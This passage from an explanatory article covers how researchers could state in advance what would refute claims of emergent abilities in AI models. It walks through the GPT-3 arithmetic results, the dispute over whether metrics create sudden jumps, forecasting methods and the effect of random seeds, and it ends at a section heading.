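# Stating in advance what would refute a claim of emergence in AI systems

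## What an emergence claim says and how one could be refuted

In AI research, an emergence claim is a claim that an ability or behaviour absent at one scale or stage of training appears at a later one in a way that nobody predicted. Researchers have made such claims about arithmetic and exam questions in large language models, about small networks that start to handle unseen examples long after fitting their training examples ("grokking"), and about models that turn broadly harmful after extra training on a narrow set of bad examples ("emergent misalignment"). Later work traced several of these reports, wholly or in part, to an artifact, which is a pattern that comes from how researchers measured, sampled or analysed the system rather than from the claimed change. One remedy, familiar from medicine and psychology, is for researchers to write down before seeing the data what result would refute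 the claim, how many training runs they will make and what they will count as a replication.

### Three-digit addition

Language models learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Their size is the number of their parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. In 2020 the company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a family of eight language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the models 2,000 random three-digit additions, each preceded by some worked examples, and accepted only the exact answer. The largest model got 80.2% right. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A plot of a score against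 model size, training data or training computation is called a scaling curve. The curve for three-digit addition is nearly flat across the smaller models and then rises steeply, whereas the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in general, falls smoothly as models grow.

At least three explanations fit the curve. One is that there may have been a real change, with the largest model having acquired a procedure for adding. Brown and colleagues leaned toward this explanation. They found that in its wrong answers the model often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was computing sums rather than recalling memorized answers.

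The jump may instead come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. If the metric credits only fully correct answers, an answer with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as gibberish, so steady improvement on single digits could stay hidden until most answers are entirely correct.

The curve may also reflect a lucky run. Training starts from random parameter values and takes its examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so runs that differ only in seed show how much the result depends on chance. Scaling curves usually plot one run per size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds and found that, with the same data and settings, one seed could give a sudden jump and another a nearly straight rise. At many sizes the results were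 bimodal, forming separate clusters of successful and failed runs. A curve with one run per size therefore jumps wherever a run from the failing cluster is followed by one from the successful cluster. Using the same seed number at every size does not solve this, because it gives unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

The published GPT-3 scores cannot decide among the three, and more than one could be true.

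### Four claims under one word

The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that on a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some threshold and is well above random beyond it.

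An emergence claim needs to state how accurate a model must be to count as having the ability. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy on addition was 8%. Someone who required the model to add correctly most of the time would have put the emergence of addition at 175 billion.

People also use the term more broadly than the definition allows. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the literature. Two of them are close to opposites: a property the developers did not explicitly train for,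 and a property the model learned from its training data. To test a claim of emergence, it helps to split it into claims about sharpness, unpredictability, novelty and cause, since a different observation would refute each one.

A claim of sharpness is about the shape of the curve between neighbouring model sizes, so results from models of intermediate size could refute it. GPT-3 has no member between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, and a gradual rise across that gap would produce the same two results as a sudden jump. Rogers and Luccioni expect that intermediate models would show a smooth transition, a guess that somebody could check. A claim of sharpness must also specify its units. Ganguli and colleagues give a second example, in which the share of generated programs that solved a programming problem rose from 6% to 13% as Google's models grew from 68 to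 138 billion parameters. This rise was seven points over a doubling in size, compared with 72 points over a thirteenfold increase for addition, and which is sharper depends on the units chosen.

Calling an ability unpredictable is a claim about forecasters. A close forecast made before the large model existed would refute it, whatever the shape of the curve, but a formula fitted afterwards would not. The record of forecasts is mixed. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In these competitions, researchers in 2021 badly underestimated the scores that language models would reach on certain tasks by 2022, but the forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much closer.

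A sharp jump in scores can still be predictable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes how Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve tasks at many checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training). On four of the tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores stayed near chance until the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, fell below a certain value. Scores then rose abruptly. The loss predicted the scores largely regardless of model size, so someone tracking it could have predicted the jump, at least for models of the same kind. The survey also cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on such tasks, so loss is not always a reliable guide to scores.

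To call an ability novel is to claim that nothing in the training data taught it, so finding relevant material in that data would refute the claim. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their test problems, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised those particular problems, but the search did not show how much other arithmetic the text contained. Rogers and Luccioni set a stricter standard, requiring proof that the data held no evidence on which the output could be based. Outsiders cannot supply that proof for a commercial model with undisclosed data, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method that would supply it even for open models. They concluded that there was no evidence for emergence in this sense. Their example is ChatGPT's ability to produce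 plausible (and often illegal) chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many chess transcripts are on the web.

The claim about cause is that scale produced the ability. A smaller model with the same ability counts against it, and there are several. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat chance while GPT-3 (175 billion) and another Google model, LaMDA (137 billion), stayed near it. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. For addition, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, got 100% of three-digit sums right after one worked example. Those sums involved no carrying, where GPT-3 tended to make mistakes, so the comparison favors the newer model. Still, Llama 3 8B is smaller than the GPT-3 model that got 8% right.

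None of this counts much against Wei and colleagues, who say outright that they do not claim any specific scale is required. The remaining causal claim is that, within one model family and with the rest held fixed, more scale brings the ability. That claim still needs a stated measure of scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher but used a similar amount of computation in training, so it is smaller by parameter count but about the same size by training computation.

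Some authors think the causal claim should also name a mechanism inside the network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, draw on the study of complex systems to argue that a jump on a benchmark is not enough to show emergence. They require a simpler, higher-level description of the system that predicts its behaviour without reference to the individual weights. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) sets three conditions: a sudden improvement on one task, simultaneous improvement on several others, and a precise structure in the data that the model learns at that moment. A jump confined to one task would not meet these conditions.

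A claim about mechanism needs its own kind of test, as the addition study by Baeumel and colleagues illustrates. They identified groups of artificial neurons that seemed to handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. Then, while the model worked on 347 + 231, which makes 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity during 261 + 512, which makes 773. If the groups are separate, the answer should become 573. If the other digits had usually changed too, the idea would have been wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the answer switched to the predicted hybrid in 51% of the trials on units, 33% on tens and 68.5% on hundreds, and changing the units group sometimes altered the tens digit as well. So the separation is real but incomplete. Because the experiment used a finished model, it does not show when in training, or at what model size, the mechanism arose.

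### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory work searches data for hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests hypotheses fixed before the data came in. Wei and colleagues did exploratory work. They went through published results, including BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tasks, and collected the curves that showed a jump. Berti and colleagues put the resulting catalogue at 137 abilities. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but anyone who keeps the curves that jump out of hundreds will keep some that jumped by chance, so the same curves cannot also serve as the test. A confirmatory study would take one task from the catalogue, predict where the jump should fall in a family of models not yet tested on it, and then test those models.

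The sceptics are in the same position. CSET notes that they devised their smoother metrics only after others had found the jumps, so it is unclear whether such metrics can predict anything.

### What philosophy of science supplies

The idea that people should specify what would refute their claims comes from Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), he held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it rules out some possible observation. "More abilities will emerge with more scale" rules out nothing, because if the largest model fails a task, a larger one may still succeed. Wei and colleagues call such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". The claim becomes testable once it names a task, a score and a model size by which the score must appear. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), with psychoanalysis in mind, Popper wrote that the criteria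 of refutation should be settled beforehand, which is the core of the remedy discussed here.

A prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone. It also depends on auxiliary assumptions about the instrument, the sample or the set-up. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in one of those assumptions, and logic alone cannot determine whether to drop the hypothesis or an assumption. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), and W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951).

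An example of this Duhem-Quine problem in emergence research comes from Wei and colleagues' account of Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Later, PaLM, which kept GPT-3's general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. When GPT-3 failed, the data fitted equally well with the claim that scale would not solve the task and the claim that a larger model would. A test could have distinguished these claims only if an upper limit on model size had been stated.

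Imre Lakatos, in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), defended scientists who respond to a failed prediction by keeping the core of their theory and changing the assumptions around it. He judged such a change by whether it predicts something new that turns out to be true or only absorbs the failure. Suppose an ability fails to appear in a large model, and defenders of the emergence claim reply that the data were poor. Their reply is fair if they also say which data would bring out the ability, and at what model size. If they don't, Lakatos would call their research programme "degenerating".

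Deborah Mayo argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe. The search for memorised sums in GPT-3's training text was a fairly severe test for copies in the two formats searched, but a weak one for arithmetic in general, because it would have missed sums in tables, columns or prose. A scaling curve with one run per size is also a weak test of a threshold, because when results are bimodal across runs, the curve can easily show a jump at a size that has nothing special about it.

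### The parts of a pre-stated test

A researcher who applies all this will have a short document, ordered so that each part builds on those before it. The example here is again three-digit addition, and the numbers are only illustrative.

1. The claim. The authors say which of the four claims they are making, about which ability, and on which axis of scale. For instance: in one family of models trained on the same text, accuracy rises by at least 50 points over some doubling of parameters.
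2. The metric. They fix the test problems and the scoring rule, here the exact answer and, alongside it, the share of correct digits. They add an instrument check, a test that the measurement itself works, such as whether the scoring program accepts a correct answer written with a comma. If the check fails, the claim is neither supported nor refuted.
3. The number of runs. They commit to, say, twenty seeds at every size and to reporting all of them, including the share that succeed.
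4. Rival causes. They list the other explanations and what each would predict. Where possible they include a negative control, a run built so that the claimed effect cannot occur, in order to count false alarms. Training the same models on text in which every sum has a random answer would do.
5. The kill criterion. They name the result on which they will give up the claim, for instance that accuracy averaged over seeds rises by less than 20 points at every doubling. A largest rise between 20 and 50 points would leave the matter undecided, and they say so now.
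6. The replication threshold. They state how many repeat results, and of what kind, they will require before calling the finding replicated. Two further families of models, trained by other teams and scored by the same rule, might be enough.
7. The dated record. They deposit all of this, before they see any data, somewhere that outsiders can check the date. This is preregistration. Without the date, a reader has no way to tell a criterion that the authors chose beforehand from one that they chose to fit the result.

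## Fixing the metric: the dispute over emergent abilities

A researcher who sets a kill criterion of, say, 20 points of accuracy has already chosen accuracy as the metric, and another scoring rule might produce a different curve from the same answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that models across the field had improved gradually and that researchers' metrics had made the improvement look sudden. The dispute took place mainly between 2022 and 2024, over models that are now long out of date, but the question of how to score a model has not changed.

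### How a smooth loss can give a sudden score

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is zero when that probability is 1. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss of a model family falls roughly as a power law in the number of parameters N, so each time N grows by a fixed factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor. Schaeffer and colleagues start from this regularity and apply it to a task whose answer is L tokens long.

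1. The loss per token is (N/c)^(−a), where c and a are positive constants for the model family.
2. The chance p of getting one token right is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.
3. Exact match gives credit only when all L tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is about p^L.

Errors are not in fact independent, as the paper admits, so the last step is an approximation.

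Suppose each digit of a five-digit answer is one token, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^5, which is about 0.03 when p is 0.5, 0.17 when p is 0.7 and 0.59 when p is 0.9. The first gain of 0.2 in p adds 14 percentage points to the score, and the second adds 42. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, improves by the same amount each time. Its expected value for an answer of L tokens is about L(1 − p), so here it falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

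The size of the test matters too. If p is 0.3, the model gets about a quarter of one percent of the answers fully right, so it will score zero on a test of 100 items about 78% of the time. The researcher would then record that the ability is absent, although the model gets 30% of the digits right. On a test of 10,000 items, the model would get about 24 answers fully right. The table shows an imagined model family in which every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss.

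| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance p of a correct digit | Wrong digits out of five | All five correct | Chance that a 100-item test scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.40 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.0006% | 99.9% |
| 10× | 1.20 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 100× | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000× | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000× | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 47% | under 0.1% |

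In the formula, multiplying the loss by L has the same effect on the curve as shrinking every model by a fixed factor. A longer answer therefore moves the rise to the right on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for model size, without making it steeper. In the imagined family, reaching the same accuracy on a five-digit answer as on a one-digit answer takes a model about 200 times as large. The rise looks sudden because the smaller models all fall on the flat part of the curve.

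The steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss falls. For the formula to produce GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, the loss on a whole answer must have fallen about elevenfold while the model grew thirteenfold. In the imagined family, the loss would have only about halved over the same growth. So the formula can reproduce the GPT-3 curve without any break, but only if the models were learning addition very quickly over that range, which is an empirical question.

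### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from the formula and tested them on the GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size, as predicted. They then generated more test problems to measure accuracy more finely, and every model scored above chance even on exact match. Finally, as predicted, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

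The predictions would have failed if the smaller models had learned nothing about addition, because edit distance would then have stayed flat along with accuracy, and a larger test would only have produced more zeros. But there were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next one down, so a smooth line through the points does not rule out a sudden change in that gap. Edit distance also rewards partial skills that fall short of adding, such as giving an answer of the right length or guessing the first digit from the rough size of the sum.

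Outsiders could not query Google's models, so the researchers used those models' published results on BIG-Bench. To find jumps automatically, they used an emergence score devised by the benchmark's creators. The score divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 54 give a score of 53, while 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give a score of 4. The formula does not account for how far apart the models are in size, so a large size gap between two models can raise the score by itself.

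At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence by this score. Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, had compiled a list of them by hand. Two metrics, exact match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on that list. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should show up under every reasonable metric.

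The 92% figure would prove nothing if those two metrics had also produced 92% of all BIG-Bench results, so its weight depends on how often BIG-Bench used them. The p^L formula also doesn't apply to multiple choice, because the model picks one option instead of producing a long answer. The score on a single question flips from 0 to 1 once the model rates the correct option above every wrong one. But the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size, and that would itself need explaining.

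LaMDA is a Google model family whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. When the researchers rescored tasks on which its scores had jumped under the multiple choice grade metric, using the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so lower is better.

Finally, they set out to create emergence in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported it. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, and the rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the curve jumped. They got a similar jump with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was classified correctly. These results show that the choice of metric can produce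 a curve like the published ones, but not that the published ones arose that way.

The paper also indicates how many opportunities there were for jumps to appear by chance. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and argues only that the ones reported so far were probably products of the analysis.

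### What the defenders replied

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned in their 2022 paper that scoring long answers by exact match may make a build-up of small improvements look like emergence. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, since performance on classification tasks also jumped.

An appendix to "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" tests whether accuracy hid gradual improvement on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped. Before presenting the curves, it describes two possible outcomes. If the loss on the correct answers stayed flat among the small models, those models were not improving. If the loss fell while accuracy stayed near chance, they were improving in a way that accuracy missed. All six tasks gave the second outcome, but the paper still calls them emergent, so neither outcome would have changed that claim. This is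 consistent with the paper's definition of emergence, which concerns only the score on the task, but it means the test could not refute emergence as defined.

Two details in the appendix support the authors. On the three tasks that required written answers, the loss fell steadily at first, then more steeply at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. They also rescored three written tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, metrics that give partial credit for answers resembling the correct one, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues responded to the second point by simulating one version of ROUGE, and found that the score dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. A metric can give partial credit and still be far from proportional to the error rate, so a promise to use "a partial-credit metric" would be too vague.

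In a fuller reply, the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but denies that this matters much. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and give little evidence of whether the model can add. Exact match is often what people care about, and on that metric the ability was absent and then present.

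His second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let someone predict the jump in the metric that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Someone who shows afterwards that the loss had been falling all along still can't predict the model size at which exact-match accuracy will jump. He adds that metrics that are smooth on some tasks are not smooth on all of them. On a task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink where it departs from its earlier trend.

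Wei also answers the objection that any curve would look smooth with enough intermediate models. He writes that this may well be true, but that performance would still be flat up to some size and rise after it, and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. Developers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but other behaviours could not be predicted even from models trained with half. Wei therefore largely gives up the claim of sharpness but defends the claim of unpredictability, while Schaeffer and colleagues had disputed both.

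*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), described earlier, tested the metric explanation directly. On four of its twelve tasks, scores stayed near chance until the general loss fell below about 2.2. These tasks were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached about the same value, and then rose.

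The Brier score also improved before the threshold, which seemed to count against the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this is misleading. Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject of a four-option test and always puts all its probability on option A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that knows just as little but gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore get halfway from 1.5 to a perfect score of 0 just by becoming less confident. An improvement counts as learning the task only below 0.75, and the models scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

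They then reread the LaMDA figure in the same way. The published values suggest that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. If this is right, much of the smooth improvement in the figure came from small models becoming less overconfident, and the LaMDA evidence no longer supports the metric explanation.

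Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a leap, with scores climbing gradually after it. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Even so, the bend remained under a continuous metric, which should not happen under the 2023 explanation.

Schaeffer then helped to revise part of the original argument. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely models' scores on each question followed the computation used to train them, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a benchmark of school science questions, about 90% of the questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens. The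 share fell to about 40% when the score counted only the probability on the listed options. Switching from that score to the Brier score made little difference, and then switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% while a tempting wrong answer goes from 1% to 5%. The model has become better at predicting the right text, but its choice has changed from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too. The paper states that continuous metrics such as the Brier score do not restore predictability, although the 2023 paper had presented switching to such metrics as revealing "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement.

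### Attempts to predict the jump

Wei had asked for a measurement on small models that would forecast exact match on a large one. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the strict pass-or-fail criterion but measured success rates at a finer resolution. Their method, PassUntil, gives a model the same problem repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, until it has passed once or twice. The success rate is passes divided by attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, the method can detect abilities that an ordinary test would record as zero.

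They trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve to each problem's success rate, and forecast the score of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. This is the result they put in the abstract, as a deviation of 0.05%. The same method's other three forecasts were too high, by about 2% on questions about dates, 3% on HumanEval for a second series of models, and 19% on guessing film titles from emojis. A simpler fit to the whole test was more accurate on the emoji task and less accurate on the others. All the forecasts were for models only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used for fitting. Anyone judging whether such a forecast succeeded needs to know beforehand which of the two methods and which of the tasks will count.

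PassUntil also allowed a stricter test of the p^L formula, which predicts a straight line when log(−log(success rate)) is plotted against the logarithm of model size. Hu and colleagues found nearly straight lines on the programming, date and emoji tasks. They also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of these, the line curved toward faster and faster improvement. The other three had too few points because the smallest models never passed. Each task had only 20 questions, so the shapes are uncertain.

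The direction of the curve matters because of a theorem in the same paper. Suppose a task has several steps and the success rate on each step follows the smooth law at its own speed. The hardest step then limits success on the whole task, and the line bends towards slower improvement. A chain of such steps cannot produce acceleration, so the acceleration in those five tasks must have another cause. The paper suggests that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow. It fits curves of this kind successfully but calls its check of the idea superficial. The paper disagrees with both camps, because better resolution makes some abilities predictable while others accelerate even on a smooth curve.

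PassUntil does not work for multiple choice, where a guess passes a quarter of the time and hides any small improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, confirmed that MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still showed emergence under a continuous probability-based metric. To handle multiple-choice tasks, they used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that guesses when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning, and with more training examples, weaker models can do so too.

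They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data. For each amount, they fit a flat line followed by a rising one to the scores and record the loss at which the two lines meet. They then fit a formula to how this loss changes as the amount of data shrinks, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

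Snell and colleagues fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same family. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. By that standard, they could predict the jump from models with about a quarter of the training computation on MMLU and mathematical word problems, and with about half on CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgement. A margin of 0.1 is not small compared with the changes being forecast. In a second experiment, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, where the loss would be only about 0.15 lower than that of the existing 70-billion-parameter model. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 of that size, so nobody could check the forecast.

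The authors say that a factor of four falls far short of the thousandfold forecasts OpenAI had reported for abilities already above chance. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose the method behind those forecasts in its GPT-4 report and acknowledged there that some abilities remained unpredictable.

Later work complicates both sides' positions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks that an earlier study had used to argue that performance scales reliably. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the others improved suddenly. The rest were unpredictable without any jump, because performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify.

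Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, one study's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean scaling law. The studies differed in details such as the architecture, the wording of the task and the number of answer options. Fixing the scoring rule in advance is therefore not enough if the researcher can still change the prompt or the answer options afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly advises that, before claiming emergence, researchers should switch to a continuous score where they can, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look at easy and hard items separately.

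Others have looked for abrupt changes that no pass-or-fail metric could have caused. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary. Some results also remain bimodal across random seeds under continuous metrics, a pattern that no change of scoring rule explains.

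*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the DataDecide project, which used 25 bodies of training text and 14 model sizes. With continuous metrics, small experiments using 0.01% of the full computation made results on five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable. The project aimed to choose between training texts, which is easier than predicting the size at which a model will start to pass a test. The dispute remains unresolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then explains that the suddenness may be a product of the metric.

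### A metric clause for 2022

Anyone who drafts a clause now knows how the results came out, so applying it to them is an illustration and not a test. But the ingredients all existed in 2022. Wei and colleagues had plotted the loss next to accuracy, and BIG-Bench supplied several metrics for many tasks. With illustrative numbers, the clause could have read:

> For each task we fix the prompt, the answer options and the scoring program. We report exact match, or accuracy for multiple choice, on at least 3,000 items wherever a program can generate them. From the same outputs we report a companion score, which is the number of wrong tokens for written answers and, for multiple choice, the correct option's share of the total probability given to all the options. We mark the level that guessing would reach on both scores. We will withdraw the claim that an ability appears sharply if the companion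 score meets two conditions. Among the models whose exact match is flat, it must already be better than guessing, and improving. Where exact match jumps, it must improve no more than one and a half times as fast, per doubling of model size, as it does on average over all the models. If fewer than three models are on the flat part, we will call the matter undecided. We will call the ability unpredictable only if our forecasts of the largest model's exact match, made from the smaller models before we score it, miss by more than ten points.

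A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand has a 95% chance of at least one success on 3,000 items. The guessing level is included because of the problem with the Brier score. The limit of one and a half is a judgement, and how strict it is depends on how the models are spaced. Among the four publicly available GPT-3 models, the last gap covers more than half of all the doublings, so the claim of sharpness would hold only if nearly four fifths of the improvement in edit distance fell within that gap.

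That claim would have failed on the published curves for GPT-3's four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Edit distance improved from the smallest model onwards, and larger test sets showed some correct answers where smaller sets had shown none. A change could still be hidden between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, but the jump in exact-match accuracy would no longer be evidence for it.

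The same clause does not rule out the claim for other tasks. Performance on phonetic transliteration jumped under every partial-credit metric in BIG-Bench. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the bend, at least in the models of Du and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the four LaMDA tasks as cases where emergence disappears, but these tasks would probably have counted as cases where it remains if the guessing levels had been drawn in.

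We can't tell from these verdicts whether the abilities were predictable, because a smooth companion score is not itself a forecast of exact match. For addition, researchers could have made a forecast with the p^L formula by measuring the share of correct digits in the models up to 13 billion parameters, extending the trend to 175 billion, and raising the result to the power of the answer's length. A forecast within ten points of 80% would have refuted the claim of unpredictability too. It would have required extrapolating to a model thirteen times the size of the largest in the fit, whereas Hu's later method extrapolated to 1.6 times the parameters and Snell's to about four times the computation.

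## How many training runs a claim needs

Even when the metric is fixed, the score from a single training run depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues measured how much by training the same small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. Their results complicate the dispute over emergent abilities and show why researchers should commit to a number of runs in advance.

### The same network, 250 times

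The researchers trained each network on one of two tasks, counting or addition. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer from the last digit to the first, with hints that mark each digit's position. The researchers trained on short problems (up to length 30 for counting and 35 for addition) and tested on longer ones (60 and 40), so a network could pass only if it had learned a rule that also works on longer problems. They varied network size by adding layers or widening them, and at every size they trained 250 networks on counting and 200 on addition.

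Two of the 250 counting seeds were chosen as extremes, one for the scaling curve that jumps most and the other for the straightest curve. They show what can happen with a single seed, but not how often. The full set of runs is more informative. On addition, the most common score jumps at a certain model size, while the average over all runs rises more gradually. The share of runs that get more than 20% of answers right also rises mostly gradually, as does the average accuracy of those runs. Someone who trains one network per size will usually get a score from whichever cluster of scores is larger at that size, and will therefore see a jump where mainly the probability of success has changed.

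The odds themselves jumped at one point, when highly successful addition runs first appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer (the researchers' measure of width). Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity the task requires. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a curve with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. Counting also has a minimum capacity. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60, regardless of width.

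When the researchers widened four-layer networks trained to count, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Among the runs that got at least half the answers right, however, accuracy kept improving as width increased. The average dipped because the number of successful runs changed. Someone who trained only a few seeds per size might have reported that wider networks count worse.

### Clusters that survive a continuous metric

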